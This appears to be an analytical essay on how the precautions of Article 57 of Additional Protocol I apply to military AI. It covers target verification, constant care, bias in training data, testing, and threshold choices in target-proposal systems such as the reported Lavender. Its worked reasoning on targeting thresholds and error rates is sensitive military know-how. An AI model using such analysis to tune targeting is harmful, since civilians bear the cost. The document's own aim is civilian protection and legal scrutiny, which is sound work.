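# Precautions in attack and the duty of constant care, applied to military AI

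## What Article 57 requires, and of whom

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight it. Much of it is in the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and in Additional Protocol I, a treaty that states negotiated at a Diplomatic Conference between 1974 and 1977. Article 57 of the Protocol lists what armed forces must do to protect civilians from their own operations, especially attacks. Some armed forces now use artificial intelligence to propose targets, and some weapons select targets themselves. Lawyers have therefore re-examined what the article requires of the people who build and use such systems.

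Article 57 builds on two other rules of IHL, distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires the parties to direct their operations only against military objectives, which are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. Some authors also use the term for combatants and for civilians who take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality allows an attack on a lawful target even if it may harm civilians nearby, unless the expected harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.

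An attack can pass both tests and still break Article 57. Suppose a commander expects a raid on an arms factory to kill a few workers, and that number is not excessive. If a raid on Sunday night would do the same damage while the building is empty, the commander has to wait until then or have a good reason not to.

### The duties in order

Article 57(1), the most general provision, requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects whenever they conduct "military operations". Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, stresses the breadth of this duty. The later paragraphs apply to attacks, meaning acts of violence against the enemy, whereas "military operations" also include troop movements, manoeuvres and retreats. Soldiers driving a convoy through a village must therefore take constant care even if they are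 not attacking anything. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, extends the point to self-driving supply vehicles, since they too can kill. Jensen also cites the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, whose experts read "constant" to mean that nobody who plans or carries out an operation may ignore its effects on civilians at any stage.

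Under the duty of target verification in Article 57(2)(a)(i), attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective and does not have special protection, as a hospital does. Quéguiner takes this to require the systematic use of the most effective means reasonably available, and more information where there is doubt. (The section on AI-proposed targets covers how much doubt the law tolerates.) He questions whether American strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 met the standard. US forces relied on intercepted satellite phones to find their targets, but a phone's location is not necessarily its owner's. Attackers also need to know what surrounds the target to estimate the harm to civilians.

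Under Article 57(2)(a)(ii), attackers must take all feasible precautions in choosing their means and methods, to avoid or at least minimise incidental civilian harm. Such precautions can include choosing the time and angle of an attack. In the Second World War, the Allies bombed factories in occupied countries when the workers were away. In the 1991 Gulf War, pilots were advised to attack urban bridges lengthwise, so that a bomb released too early or too late would fall in the river and not on houses. Writers disagree on whether the rule also obliges a force to use its most precise weapons. Quéguiner concedes that most leave the choice to the commander. Some object that a stricter rule would hold rich armies to a higher standard than poor ones. Quéguiner replies that the word "feasible" already makes the standard relative. In his view, states need not buy precision weapons, but those that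 have them must use them where practically possible.

Under the proportionality rule in Article 57(2)(a)(iii), planners must refrain from launching an attack if they expect it to cause excessive civilian harm. The rule does not include the word "feasible". In a written submission, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2020) called the prohibition "absolute and not subject to feasibility". Attackers therefore cannot argue that refraining from such an attack was impracticable, although they may make that argument about a precaution.

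Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the attack would cause excessive civilian harm. The duty falls on the people carrying out the attack as well as on the planners. On 14 April 1999, after NATO aircraft had already struck a convoy in Yugoslavia several times, planners began to doubt that it was military. They held off for more than twenty minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and called off the attacks when it reported civilian vehicles among the military ones. In the same campaign, a pilot who had already fired at a radar noticed a church close by and steered the weapon into some woods.

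Article 57(2)(c) requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". Timing strongly affects whether a warning works. NATO warned the Yugoslav authorities on 12 April 1999 that it might strike the state broadcaster in Belgrade, then bombed it on 23 April. Quéguiner writes that by then nobody found the threat plausible. Civilians who stay behind after a warning keep their protection. Where several targets would yield a similar military advantage, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to pick the one that endangers civilians least. For example, an attacker must cut telephone lines in open country rather than bomb the exchange in town if cutting the lines would work as well.

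### What "feasible" means, and how to judge an attacker

Several states, including Britain, Canada, Germany and Italy, declared when they ratified the Protocol that they understood feasible precautions to be those that are practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances of the time, humanitarian and military. Britain had earlier proposed a formula that mentioned the success of military operations but not humanitarian considerations. Critics thought this would allow states to put military interests first, and Britain added humanitarian considerations when it ratified.

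Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, lists the military considerations that may properly count in judging what is feasible: the danger to soldiers sent to gather more information, other demands on scarce reconnaissance, and which weapons are available. The ICRC's online casebook adds the importance and urgency of destroying the target, and notes that what is feasible remains controversial in many cases. The standard therefore depends on the situation, so a patrol under fire can check less than a headquarters that has watched a building for a month.

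The drafters could have chosen a much stricter duty to verify targets. The ICRC's *Draft additional protocols* of 1973 offered the conference two versions. Planners either "shall ensure" that their targets are duly identified as military objectives or "shall take all reasonable steps to ensure" it. As Sari recounts, the British delegation objected that "shall ensure" implied an absolute obligation, which it thought unrealistic. The Belgian delegation drew on the civil-law distinction between a duty to use certain means and a duty to reach a certain result, and concluded that precautions were a duty as to means. The conference settled on "everything feasible".

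Verification is therefore a duty of conduct. An attacker who does everything feasible to verify the target has complied, even if the attack hits a civilian house by mistake. Bombing a building on mere suspicion breaches the duty, even if the building turns out to be a barracks.

A court or investigator therefore has to assess the decision as it stood when the attacker took it, disregarding what came to light afterwards. Britain recorded on ratification that commanders necessarily act on their assessment of the information reasonably available to them at the time. In the appeal of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, the judges asked in 2019 whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that the object was in military use. But "reasonably available" covers more than what the commander knew, so it gives little protection to one who never asked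 for a report that was available on request.

The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows how hard the standard can be to apply. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign, an American aircraft hit the embassy and killed three people. The planners had meant to destroy a Yugoslav military procurement office a few hundred metres away, but they had its location wrong, and the databases that should have caught the error did not show the embassy at its current site. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) appointed a committee to review the campaign. In its *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000), the committee declined to blame the aircrew, who had attacked the target they were given, and thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible for wrong information from another agency.

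The committee's general account of verification applies more directly to AI. It held that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about potential targets, so the duty starts well before aircraft take off. The commander must also direct forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly during operations. The committee added that if precautions have worked in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures do not necessarily make them inadequate. Quéguiner accepts this only in part, arguing that investigators must still examine the individual incident and that repeated failures oblige the force to change its precautions.

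His caution seems right, and the embassy case supports it. The committee was asking whom to prosecute, but state responsibility depends on whether the United States did everything feasible to verify the target. It could have failed to do so even if no individual was guilty. The crew could hardly have discovered an error in other people's maps and databases. Soldiers who receive their targets from software may be in much the same position.

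### Who owes the duties

Article 57(2)(a) addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". At the Diplomatic Conference, the Swiss delegation complained that this wording could give junior soldiers a responsibility that belonged to their superiors, and announced that Switzerland would read it as covering only the high command. Austria took a similar position. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which Jensen quotes, a very large majority of delegations wanted one provision to cover every situation, including close combat, in which a junior officer may have to make grave decisions about civilians. Switzerland withdrew its reservation in 2005. Sari finds that the broad reading is dominant in state practice and cites the British military manual, under which responsibility extends from commanders-in-chief down to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. The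 test is whether the person has any discretion in how to carry out the attack.

Several people can therefore owe the duty for the same strike. Planners who never see the target depend on intelligence staff. Quéguiner would hold the intelligence services responsible if their information was unreliable, and the planners responsible if the information was reliable but they decided negligently. It is less clear whether the duty extends to the engineers who develop a targeting system, a question discussed in the next section.

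The United States and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I. Customary law, the rules that states follow in practice and accept as law, still binds them because it does not depend on ratification. Jensen, who does not favor new restrictions on autonomous weapons, treats Article 57(2) as a codification of custom that binds every state. Both countries' own institutions have accepted the substance of target verification. The US Department of Defense's manual lists feasible precautions for verifying a target, beginning with a review of the accuracy and reliability of the supporting information. Israel's Supreme Court, ruling on targeted killings in 2006, required "information which has been most thoroughly verified" about the identity and activity of a civilian whom the army wants to attack for taking part in hostilities.

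### The dispute over constant care

There is less agreement about Article 57(1). In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024), the legal scholar Asaf Lubin says that constant care is "definitively" binding as custom. He cites the ICTY's judgment in *Kupreškić*, a case about a massacre in a Bosnian village, which found that no state appeared to contest the norm, including states not party to the Protocol. He also cites Rule 15 (*Precautions in Attack*) of the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law by Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck. Rule 15 repeats the constant care formula and, Lubin notes, applies it in civil wars too.

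Lubin interprets the duty as covering the collection and management of data in support of combat, whoever does the work, and as applying in peacetime. One of his examples is the "targeting bank", a set of cards on possible targets that a military compiles before a war. A building that was a weapons store when an analyst wrote the card may since have become a kindergarten, so somebody has to keep checking the cards. He would also use the duty to protect privacy and other digital rights.

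Michael Schmitt, another scholar of the law of war, calls it "an open question" whether Article 57(1) reflects customary international law. Even if it does, he finds its meaning uncertain in concrete situations. Lubin quotes these doubts and says he shares them, at least about the duty's scope.

The evidence for a customary duty is stronger than the evidence for the content Lubin gives it. In *Kupreškić* the judges discussed Articles 57 and 58 together, in connection with attacks, and did not mention databases. The commentary to Rule 15 describes constant care as a basic rule that the specific rules after it develop further, which leaves open how much it requires on its own. Quéguiner makes the better argument for independent content, reasoning from the text that a duty that applies to all military operations must require something in operations where no attack takes place and the other paragraphs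 do not apply. That argument supports Lubin on the out-of-date target card, which could get children killed, but it is much harder to derive a general law of data protection in war from it.

Some scholars and practitioners regard proportionality as a last safeguard, relevant only when a force has met its duty of constant care and taken every feasible precaution, and some civilian harm still looks unavoidable. Even then, on this view, the force must keep reconsidering its precautions while it weighs that harm, because circumstances change. Article 57 does not explicitly set out this sequence, but there are practical reasons to follow it. Commanders cannot know how much harm to weigh until they know how much the precautions will prevent, and a commander who starts with an acceptable number of deaths may stop looking for ways to cause fewer.

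### Two kinds of system

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, estimates harm or suggests actions, while a human takes the decision. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI makes the same distinction. Sari points to a legal and a practical difference. An autonomous weapon applies force itself, so the rules on weapons govern it. It also has to work largely with the sensors and processing power it carries, which are far more limited than those available to a headquarters. The Phalanx gun, an early autonomous weapon in service on warships since 1980, detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without an operator's input during the engagement.

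## Designing, training and testing a system

Before a commander uses a targeting system, engineers and officials have made many of the choices that determine whom it will endanger. They have chosen its training data, defined what a target looks like and decided how much testing is enough. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 57 governs those choices directly or only the later decision to rely on the system in an attack.

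### Whether the duties apply before an operation

Lubin takes the broadest view, extending constant care to data work in peacetime. Writing for the Lieber Institute, he limits the duty with a "proximity test", based on how closely the work is related to combat. Labelling drone footage to train a target-recognition model would presumably meet it. Training a general language model for the public is much further from combat, even if an army later buys access. Lubin admits that the test is subjective, and that data collected for other purposes may later become useful in combat. He still wants militaries to build constant care into the design of AI projects, through continuous weapons reviews and human rights impact assessments.

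Bruun and Bo (2025), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argue more narrowly in *‘Constant care’ must be taken to address bias in military AI* that reducing bias may be a legal obligation, because IHL requires positive steps to minimise harm to civilians. By bias they mean a systematic, unfair and often unintended inclination towards or against certain groups. In the full study, SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, they write that feasible precautions "arguably" include due diligence in design. Developers who negligently relied on data from Western media alone might fail to meet that standard. But they also ask states to say what IHL requires here, so they do not treat their reading of the law as settled.

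There are good textual arguments that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I does not govern development. Article 57(1) applies "in the conduct of military operations", and a peacetime contract to label images is hard to describe as an operation. Article 57(2)(a) applies to those who plan or decide upon an attack, and an engineer with no particular attack in mind does neither. The Protocol also deals with development separately. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The drafters would have had less need for Article 36 if Article 57 already governed development.

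Article 36 has large gaps, however. It does not forbid a state to develop or possess a weapon that it could not lawfully use, as Sari and Evans (2026) point out in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*. It may not cover most decision-support systems either. Sari and Evans argue that software that merely informs a commander's decision is neither a means nor a method of attack, and would become a method only if the targets it nominated went straight to the forces that strike them, with no decision in between. They are interpreting Article 57(2)(a)(ii), but similar reasoning would exclude much targeting software from Article 36.

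In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed, by 159 votes to two, that international law applies to "matters governed by it" throughout the life cycle of military AI. That wording does not settle the dispute over whether Article 57 governs design. The argument that the article applies directly is convincing for work that is part of ongoing operations, such as maintaining target records or adjusting a model during a war. For peacetime engineering, the argument depends heavily on how much one reads into the word "constant".

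### How target verification limits what a force can use

The duty to verify a target applies only when a commander plans an attack, but meeting it depends on tests that somebody should have run earlier. Suppose an army has software that identifies rocket launchers in drone footage, but nobody has measured how often it mistakes a lorry for one. A commander who relies on the software alone cannot know whether its identifications are reliable.

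Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) makes this argument in general terms: the duties in Article 57 presuppose that attackers can foresee, with sufficient confidence, how a system will perform where they use it. Attackers who cannot do so break the rules even if no civilian is hurt, which fits with verification being a duty of conduct.

Sari and Evans analyse a hypothetical case from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, in which a commander orders a strike on the advice of software, and flawed data about civilian movements lead to excessive harm. They argue that the commander had two lawful options. One was to rely on the system, given good grounds for believing that it met the legal standard, while also considering other available information. The other was to have staff review the output. If the system is opaque, staff might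 have to collect and reassess all the intelligence, which would remove much of the reason for having the system. Striking without either safeguard would be "no better than flipping a coin". Commanders need not test the software personally, and may rely on the work of developers, testers and reviewers. Natali Gbele reaches a similar conclusion in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), arguing that a force that targets with AI must verify the system's reliability as well as the target.

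This indirect argument is the stronger of the two, because it needs no theory of peacetime duties. But a force may still use an untested system if its staff independently check every proposal, and the law takes effect only after the money has been spent. Sari and Evans warn that a defence ministry could then have to choose between an expensive redesign and deploying a system that may break the law.

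A lack of error rates may excuse a commander in the middle of a war, but it is a poor excuse for a state that had years to test the system. Software that evaluates intelligence is also part of the effective intelligence system that the ICTY committee required.

### Training data and bias

To know how a system will perform in a particular place, developers need training data that represent that place. SIPRI describes two ways unrepresentative data or mistaken assumptions can lead to civilian deaths.

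The system may mistake civilians for lawful targets. This is most likely where fighters wear no uniform and developers have to use proxy features, which are observable traits that suggest someone is a lawful target but do not make them one. A developer might treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers use them too. A system might classify groups of men with rifles as fighters when they are hunting or celebrating. It might also misclassify buildings, for example by mistaking a religious gathering for activity at a command post.

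A system may fail to detect civilians near a target. If its training images include few people in wheelchairs, it may miss them. If it infers the presence of civilians from phone activity, it will undercount people too poor to own a phone. Even if the target is lawful, the commander will then underestimate the harm to civilians and may choose the wrong weapon or approve a disproportionate attack.

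SIPRI's researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed five experts and held a workshop in Stockholm in February 2025. The 15 invited experts came from governments, civil society, industry, academia and the ICRC, and SIPRI lists Palantir and OpenAI among the organisations represented. They discussed hypothetical attacks on people and on objects, and software that estimates civilian harm. The researchers did not test any system, so the study offers informed reasoning about how systems could fail but no indication of how often such failures occur.

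Data from an earlier war can mislead in similar ways. *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, an article on the American law and security site Just Security, compares two strikes on civilian cars. In Kabul in August 2021, an American drone killed an aid worker and nine other civilians after he had loaded water jugs into his car. In southern Lebanon in November 2023, an Israeli missile killed a grandmother and three granddaughters after their family had done the same. The article raises the possibility that software had learned to associate such loading with car bombs, but notes that outsiders cannot know how either target was selected.

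SIPRI acknowledges that collecting better data may require more surveillance of civilians, since developers need to know how members of a population move, dress, talk and gather to represent it accurately. This is a particular difficulty for Lubin, who wants the duty of constant care to protect privacy in war, because applying the same duty to target recognition would push armies to collect more data. Developers may also be unable to foresee where a system will be used, especially if it is built on a general-purpose model that a private company has already trained.

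### Testing in the conditions of use

Engineers can seldom prove mathematically how a machine-learning system will behave. Human Rights Watch notes that they rely mainly on simulations and operational trials, which give only partial information. Complete predictability is therefore an unreasonable requirement, but a force can test a system in conditions close to those of its intended use and record how often it fails.

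Testing needs to measure at least the fraction of flagged people or objects that are not lawful targets and the fraction of civilians present whom the system misses. An overall average is not enough, because it can hide a failure to detect a small group. If wheelchair users make up one per cent of a town, a system that misses all of them and detects everyone else will still score 99 per cent. SIPRI therefore suggests that weapons reviews compare results across demographic groups.

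The tests also have to include the people who will use the system. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue that the model, data, interface, operators, command structure and pace of work should be evaluated together. A model that does well on a fixed benchmark may do badly when staff have seconds to judge each of thousands of outputs. Shoker and Dorsey also write that AI companies set most of their own safety standards, and that the companies' tests for releasing a model do not cover military decision support or international law.

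A force can easily measure the wrong thing. Shoker and Dorsey also describe a US Department of Defense claim that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 per cent in an army exercise. The figure does not measure whether the information was correct. During 2025, the department's centre for civilian protection shrank from roughly 40 people to nine, leaving fewer staff to check the accuracy of such information.

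Recognition of protected emblems, such as the red cross and red crescent, is comparatively easy to test. Just Security reports that the Department of Defense has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise humanitarian workers. Such a requirement is needed because aid agencies often travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, work from guarded compounds and stay in contact with armed groups, all of which software can mistake for military activity. Many use their own logos instead of the treaty emblems. The article proposes pass/fail tests in which software must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. Commanders would also have to certify before deployment that the system had been validated for local aid groups and civilian conditions.

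An enemy could abuse such a rule by painting a red cross on an ammunition lorry. For decision-support software the drawback would be modest, since an analyst could still nominate the lorry after further investigation. The article goes too far in treating the missing requirement as a plain breach of Article 57, which does not prescribe any particular test. Still, a force that could easily run this test and chose not to would struggle to show that it had done everything feasible.

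Surrender is difficult for a system to recognize. SIPRI's workshop considered a loitering munition, a weapon that circles until it finds a target, which would not attack if it detected arms raised above the head. Participants objected that people signal surrender differently in different cultures. The available data also contain few examples of surrender for developers to train on.

### Target records, updates and logs

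A well-tested system can still produce a terrible result if it relies on an old record, such as the out-of-date target card in Lubin's example. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed at least 165 pupils. Gbele recounts press reports of internal American inquiries, which suggested that outdated intelligence had labelled the building as military. The building was next to a Revolutionary Guard compound but physically separate from it, and had long been a school.

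The internal report blamed human error and denied that the technology had caused the mistake. By April 2026 nobody had publicly established what part, if any, AI had played. The case is still strong evidence for keeping records current. Journalists identified the school from open sources, so checking the record appears to have been feasible. Gbele argues that software makes outdated records a more serious problem because it can quickly carry an old error into later stages of targeting.

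The population can also change. SIPRI cites figures showing that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent in war. A model trained on peacetime data may therefore become less accurate even if nobody alters it. Suppliers also alter these systems. SIPRI's *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026) describes products that their makers will need to constantly monitor, update and refine during use. An error rate measured on one version is weak evidence about the next, so a force needs to repeat the relevant tests after each significant update and at intervals between updates.

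Logs make it possible to judge compliance afterwards. A useful log would record the software version, the data it received, its output, the checks that staff made and the decision they took. Article 57 does not mention records, but if repeated failures oblige a force to change its precautions, as Quéguiner argues, the force needs a way to notice them. Some technical experts told SIPRI that nobody can adequately audit machine-learning systems because their workings are too opaque. That objection matters less for a log of inputs and decisions, which can show that an analyst never opened the latest satellite image even if nobody can explain how the model works.

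Outsiders may never see such logs. After the Kabul strike, the Department of Defense's inspector general kept the investigation report classified. A proposal in Just Security would have Congress require the department to disclose when targeting algorithms, including those that only support a decision, are involved in civilian harm.

### The position of companies

Private companies make many of these design choices, but IHL places few direct duties on them as designers. They are not parties to the Geneva Conventions. Britain accepts that it must ensure respect for the Conventions by everyone within its jurisdiction, which Sari and Evans take to include AI developers. This duty adds little at the design stage, where there are few rules to enforce. Article 36 does not apply to a firm that develops a weapon independently of government.

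Domestic law goes further, though mostly once a system is in use or ready for export. Under Britain's Geneva Conventions Act 1957, a supplier's employee may commit a crime by aiding a grave breach, such as an indiscriminate attack launched in the knowledge that it will cause excessive civilian harm. Britain also refuses export licences where there is a clear risk that the goods will be used for serious violations. The ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices?* (2026) examines whether AI targeting providers could be liable for war crimes under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court. Other standards are voluntary, including the *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026), which UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, wrote for companies.

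Suppliers' work during a war may change their legal position. An engineer who adjusts a target-recognition model between strikes is much closer to "the conduct of military operations" than one who trained it years before. If a company acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, its conduct also counts as the state's own. SIPRI's October 2026 backgrounder adds that companies may become targets, noting that Iran struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates earlier that year.

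The main responsibility stays with the state that buys the system. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, found almost no mention of IHL on the websites and recruitment pages of companies including Anduril, Palantir, Anthropic and Lockheed Martin. They urge states to test suppliers' claims independently and to require companies by contract to disclose legally relevant information. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but SIPRI found it unclear whether other states share this position.

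## Checking targets that a decision-support system proposes

Even a well-tested system will propose some wrong targets, and the force using it has to identify those errors before it attacks. Writers on this task have mostly concentrated on the officer who approves or rejects each proposal. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, examines the whole process. Officials first decide which classes of people or objects are lawful targets, then choose a method and a set of features for sorting individuals into those classes. The system then proposes targets, a human confirms or rejects each one, and somebody has to locate the person or object.

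Wolf argues that the duty to verify targets applies at each of these stages, because care at one stage is useless if the force is careless at the next. For example, planners might gather solid evidence that a factory is a lawful target, but then order pilots to bomb from too high to tell it apart from nearby civilian factories.

### Lavender and Where's Daddy?

Wolf's running example is a pair of systems that Israel reportedly used in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender rated almost every resident from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a fighter for Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The reported number of alleged targets was 37,000 (UPI, 2024). A source in the +972 report said that officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024). The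 officers reportedly knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. A second system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted operators when a target arrived home.

The Israeli military disputes this account. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes its reply, which called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of people eligible for attack. The military also said that analysts must independently verify that each target is acceptable under international law and Israel's own restrictions (Washington Times, 2024).

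Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. They suggest that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy, but accepts that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems.

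If the military's account is right, the legal question is how independently the analysts examined the targets. An analyst who rechecks the phone records used to produce a rating is still relying on the same source as the system.

### From a legal category to a set of features

Legal qualification is still a human task. Nothing in the reports suggests that Lavender decided whether members of Hamas's military wing were lawful targets. The danger at this stage is that humans define the target class too broadly. Hamas also ran Gaza's civil administration, so a class defined as "Hamas members" could include clerks. Later checks would not catch the error, because the reviewer would be applying the same wrong definition as the software. Lawyers therefore need to examine the definition both before and after engineers turn it into data. The problem affects objects too. *Speed, Scale and Disregard*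 (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a brief for the Norwegian Refugee Council, lists overly broad definitions of military objectives among the causes of civilian harm in current wars.

If analysts make fewer mistakes without AI than with it, a force could take the precaution of having them work without it, though this is slower. Whether the force must do so depends on whether it is feasible. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why analysts using AI should be less accurate.

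The choice of features is harder. A system can sometimes look for what makes someone a lawful target, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group, but more often it relies on proxy features. Even a uniform is a proxy for membership in the enemy's forces, which is what makes soldiers lawful targets, though it is a very reliable one in most wars between states. Fighters in Gaza wore no uniform, and Israel reportedly used features such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. Civilians fleeing bombardment also change address often, so that feature probably became less informative once the war began.

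A system can identify lawful targets more reliably by combining features that are weak evidence on their own. In Wolf's illustration, a person with all ten features in a set has a 90 per cent probability of being a lawful target, and a person with nine has a 75 or 80 per cent probability. The first precaution is to measure how often a given combination is wrong, so that commanders can judge whether a better combination is worth the delay. Halving the errors saves far more civilians if two proposals in ten are wrong than if one in a hundred is, so a delay that is feasible in the first situation may not be in the second. If the share of wrong proposals is extremely high and reviewers do not correct the errors, Wolf thinks that using the method may amount to an indiscriminate attack.

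### What a threshold does

Somebody also has to choose the rating at which the system proposes a person as a target, and this choice matters a great deal. To use invented numbers, suppose a system assesses a million people, of whom 20,000 are lawful targets.

| Setting | Lawful targets on the list | Others on the list | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 10,000 | 98 | 1% |
| Looser threshold | 18,000 | 4,900 | 21% |
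| Looser threshold, after a human check | 17,100 | 2,450 | 12.5% |

At the looser setting, the system wrongly flags only 0.5 per cent of the civilians it assesses, but more than a fifth of the people on its list are civilians because the population contains 49 civilians for every lawful target. A supplier could truthfully advertise the system as 99.5 per cent accurate on civilians. Anyone who quotes an error rate for such a system therefore needs to say whether it is the share of civilians who are wrongly flagged or the share of people on the list who are civilians. Wolf's article uses "rate of false positives" for both.

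The strict threshold misses half of the lawful targets, and Wolf accepts that commanders may weigh that military disadvantage. But a commander considering a looser threshold should look at the names it would add. Of these 12,802 names, 4,802 (37.5 per cent) belong to civilians. The average of 21 per cent obscures this because it combines the most certain cases with the doubtful ones.

The last row assumes that reviewers catch half of the errors and wrongly reject 5 per cent of the correct proposals. One in eight of the names they approve is still wrong. To bring that share back to 1 per cent, they would have to catch more than 96 per cent of the errors. Reviewing all 22,900 names takes about 127 hours at 20 seconds each and about 3,800 hours at ten minutes each. Twenty analysts working ten hours a day would finish within a day at the faster pace and in 19 days at the slower one.

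### How much doubt the law allows

Article 50(1) of the Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Read literally, this would rule out even attacks based on the strict list, since there is a 1 per cent doubt about the average name on it.

States do not read the rule that way. Britain declared on ratification that it applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information. Britain and France declared that it does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops or preserve the military situation. Spain declared that commanders need only the relevant information that was available at the time and that they were able to obtain. Under the US Department of Defense's manual, as revised in 2023, commanders are to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military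 objectives.

None of these standards sets a numerical threshold for certainty. They describe a judgement about a particular person, and they allow more doubt when waiting is more dangerous. A soldier who sees a man reach for what may be a weapon can act on less evidence than a planner who has a week to decide. Governments also have a political reason to avoid a figure, because stating one would reveal how many civilians they were prepared to attack by mistake.

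Software still needs a numerical threshold, so whoever sets it is settling a legal question that states have left open. A commander with legal advice should set it, not an engineer choosing a default. "Substantial" is vague, but a one-in-five doubt about a person whom nobody has yet investigated surely qualifies. Analysts could lawfully use the looser list as a source of leads to investigate, but it could not justify attacks on its own.

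### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Wolf describes two ways for a human to catch a wrong proposal. Reviewers can look at some of the system's own data and judge whether the proposal seems right, or they can check a feature that the system has not used. The reported check that a target was male is the second kind. It would catch a woman the system flagged by mistake, but not a civilian man. If the system learned from the records of known male fighters, most of the people it flagged by mistake were probably men.

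Recent experiments with military subjects give mixed evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Many lawyers expect this bias to make reviewers check proposed targets badly.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The researchers then gave them advice that was sometimes wrong, told them it came from an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. Across all trials with the easier images, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent and the public in 9.0 per cent. In a statistical model limited to trials in which the AI was wrong,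 the predicted rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make distrust the bigger problem. This result looks doubtful. The researchers say they analysed cases in which the AI contradicted the participant. But the 236 cadets had five easier trials each, and 44 per cent of these came with AI advice. That makes about 519 trials with advice, and the analysis covers 516, nearly all of them. It therefore seems to include trials in which the participant already agreed with the AI, and to count keeping a right answer as rejecting good advice.

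*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, comes closer to real targeting. The researchers built a replica of a military decision-support system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially when expected civilian harm was high. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky stresses in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that this is a single study with clear limitations. The Australian Army Research Centre also reports, based on realistic simulations, that people may not always give weight to what an AI tells them.

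These results count against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes, but they do not show that reviewers catch errors in practice. A reviewer who distrusts every proposal equally is less willing to approve strikes but no better at telling good proposals from bad ones. The cadets could see the aircraft, whereas an analyst cannot see whether a man belongs to an armed group. Neither experiment tested people who had already reviewed many proposals over a long week. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people missed more errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, so reviewers may be least alert when the threshold is strict and mistakes are rare.

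Reviewers also cannot consider alternatives that the system does not show them. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a system that filters out competing hypotheses and presents one "best" target. The commander may examine that target carefully without learning that the data also fitted another explanation.

A force can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many they find, much as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans. Commanders could then use the measured rate in place of the 50 per cent assumed in the example above. Reviewers need a source that the system did not use, the power to reject a proposal without penalty, and enough time to check it.

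### Finding the person

Lavender reportedly produced names, and somebody then had to find the people named. As Sari argues, the duty of verification continues until the force has identified the person or object it will attack. Wolf separates this identification stage from classification because it can fail independently. A system may track a phone that its owner has lent to his brother, or match a face to the wrong man. Requiring a closer match reduces such errors but misses more real targets.

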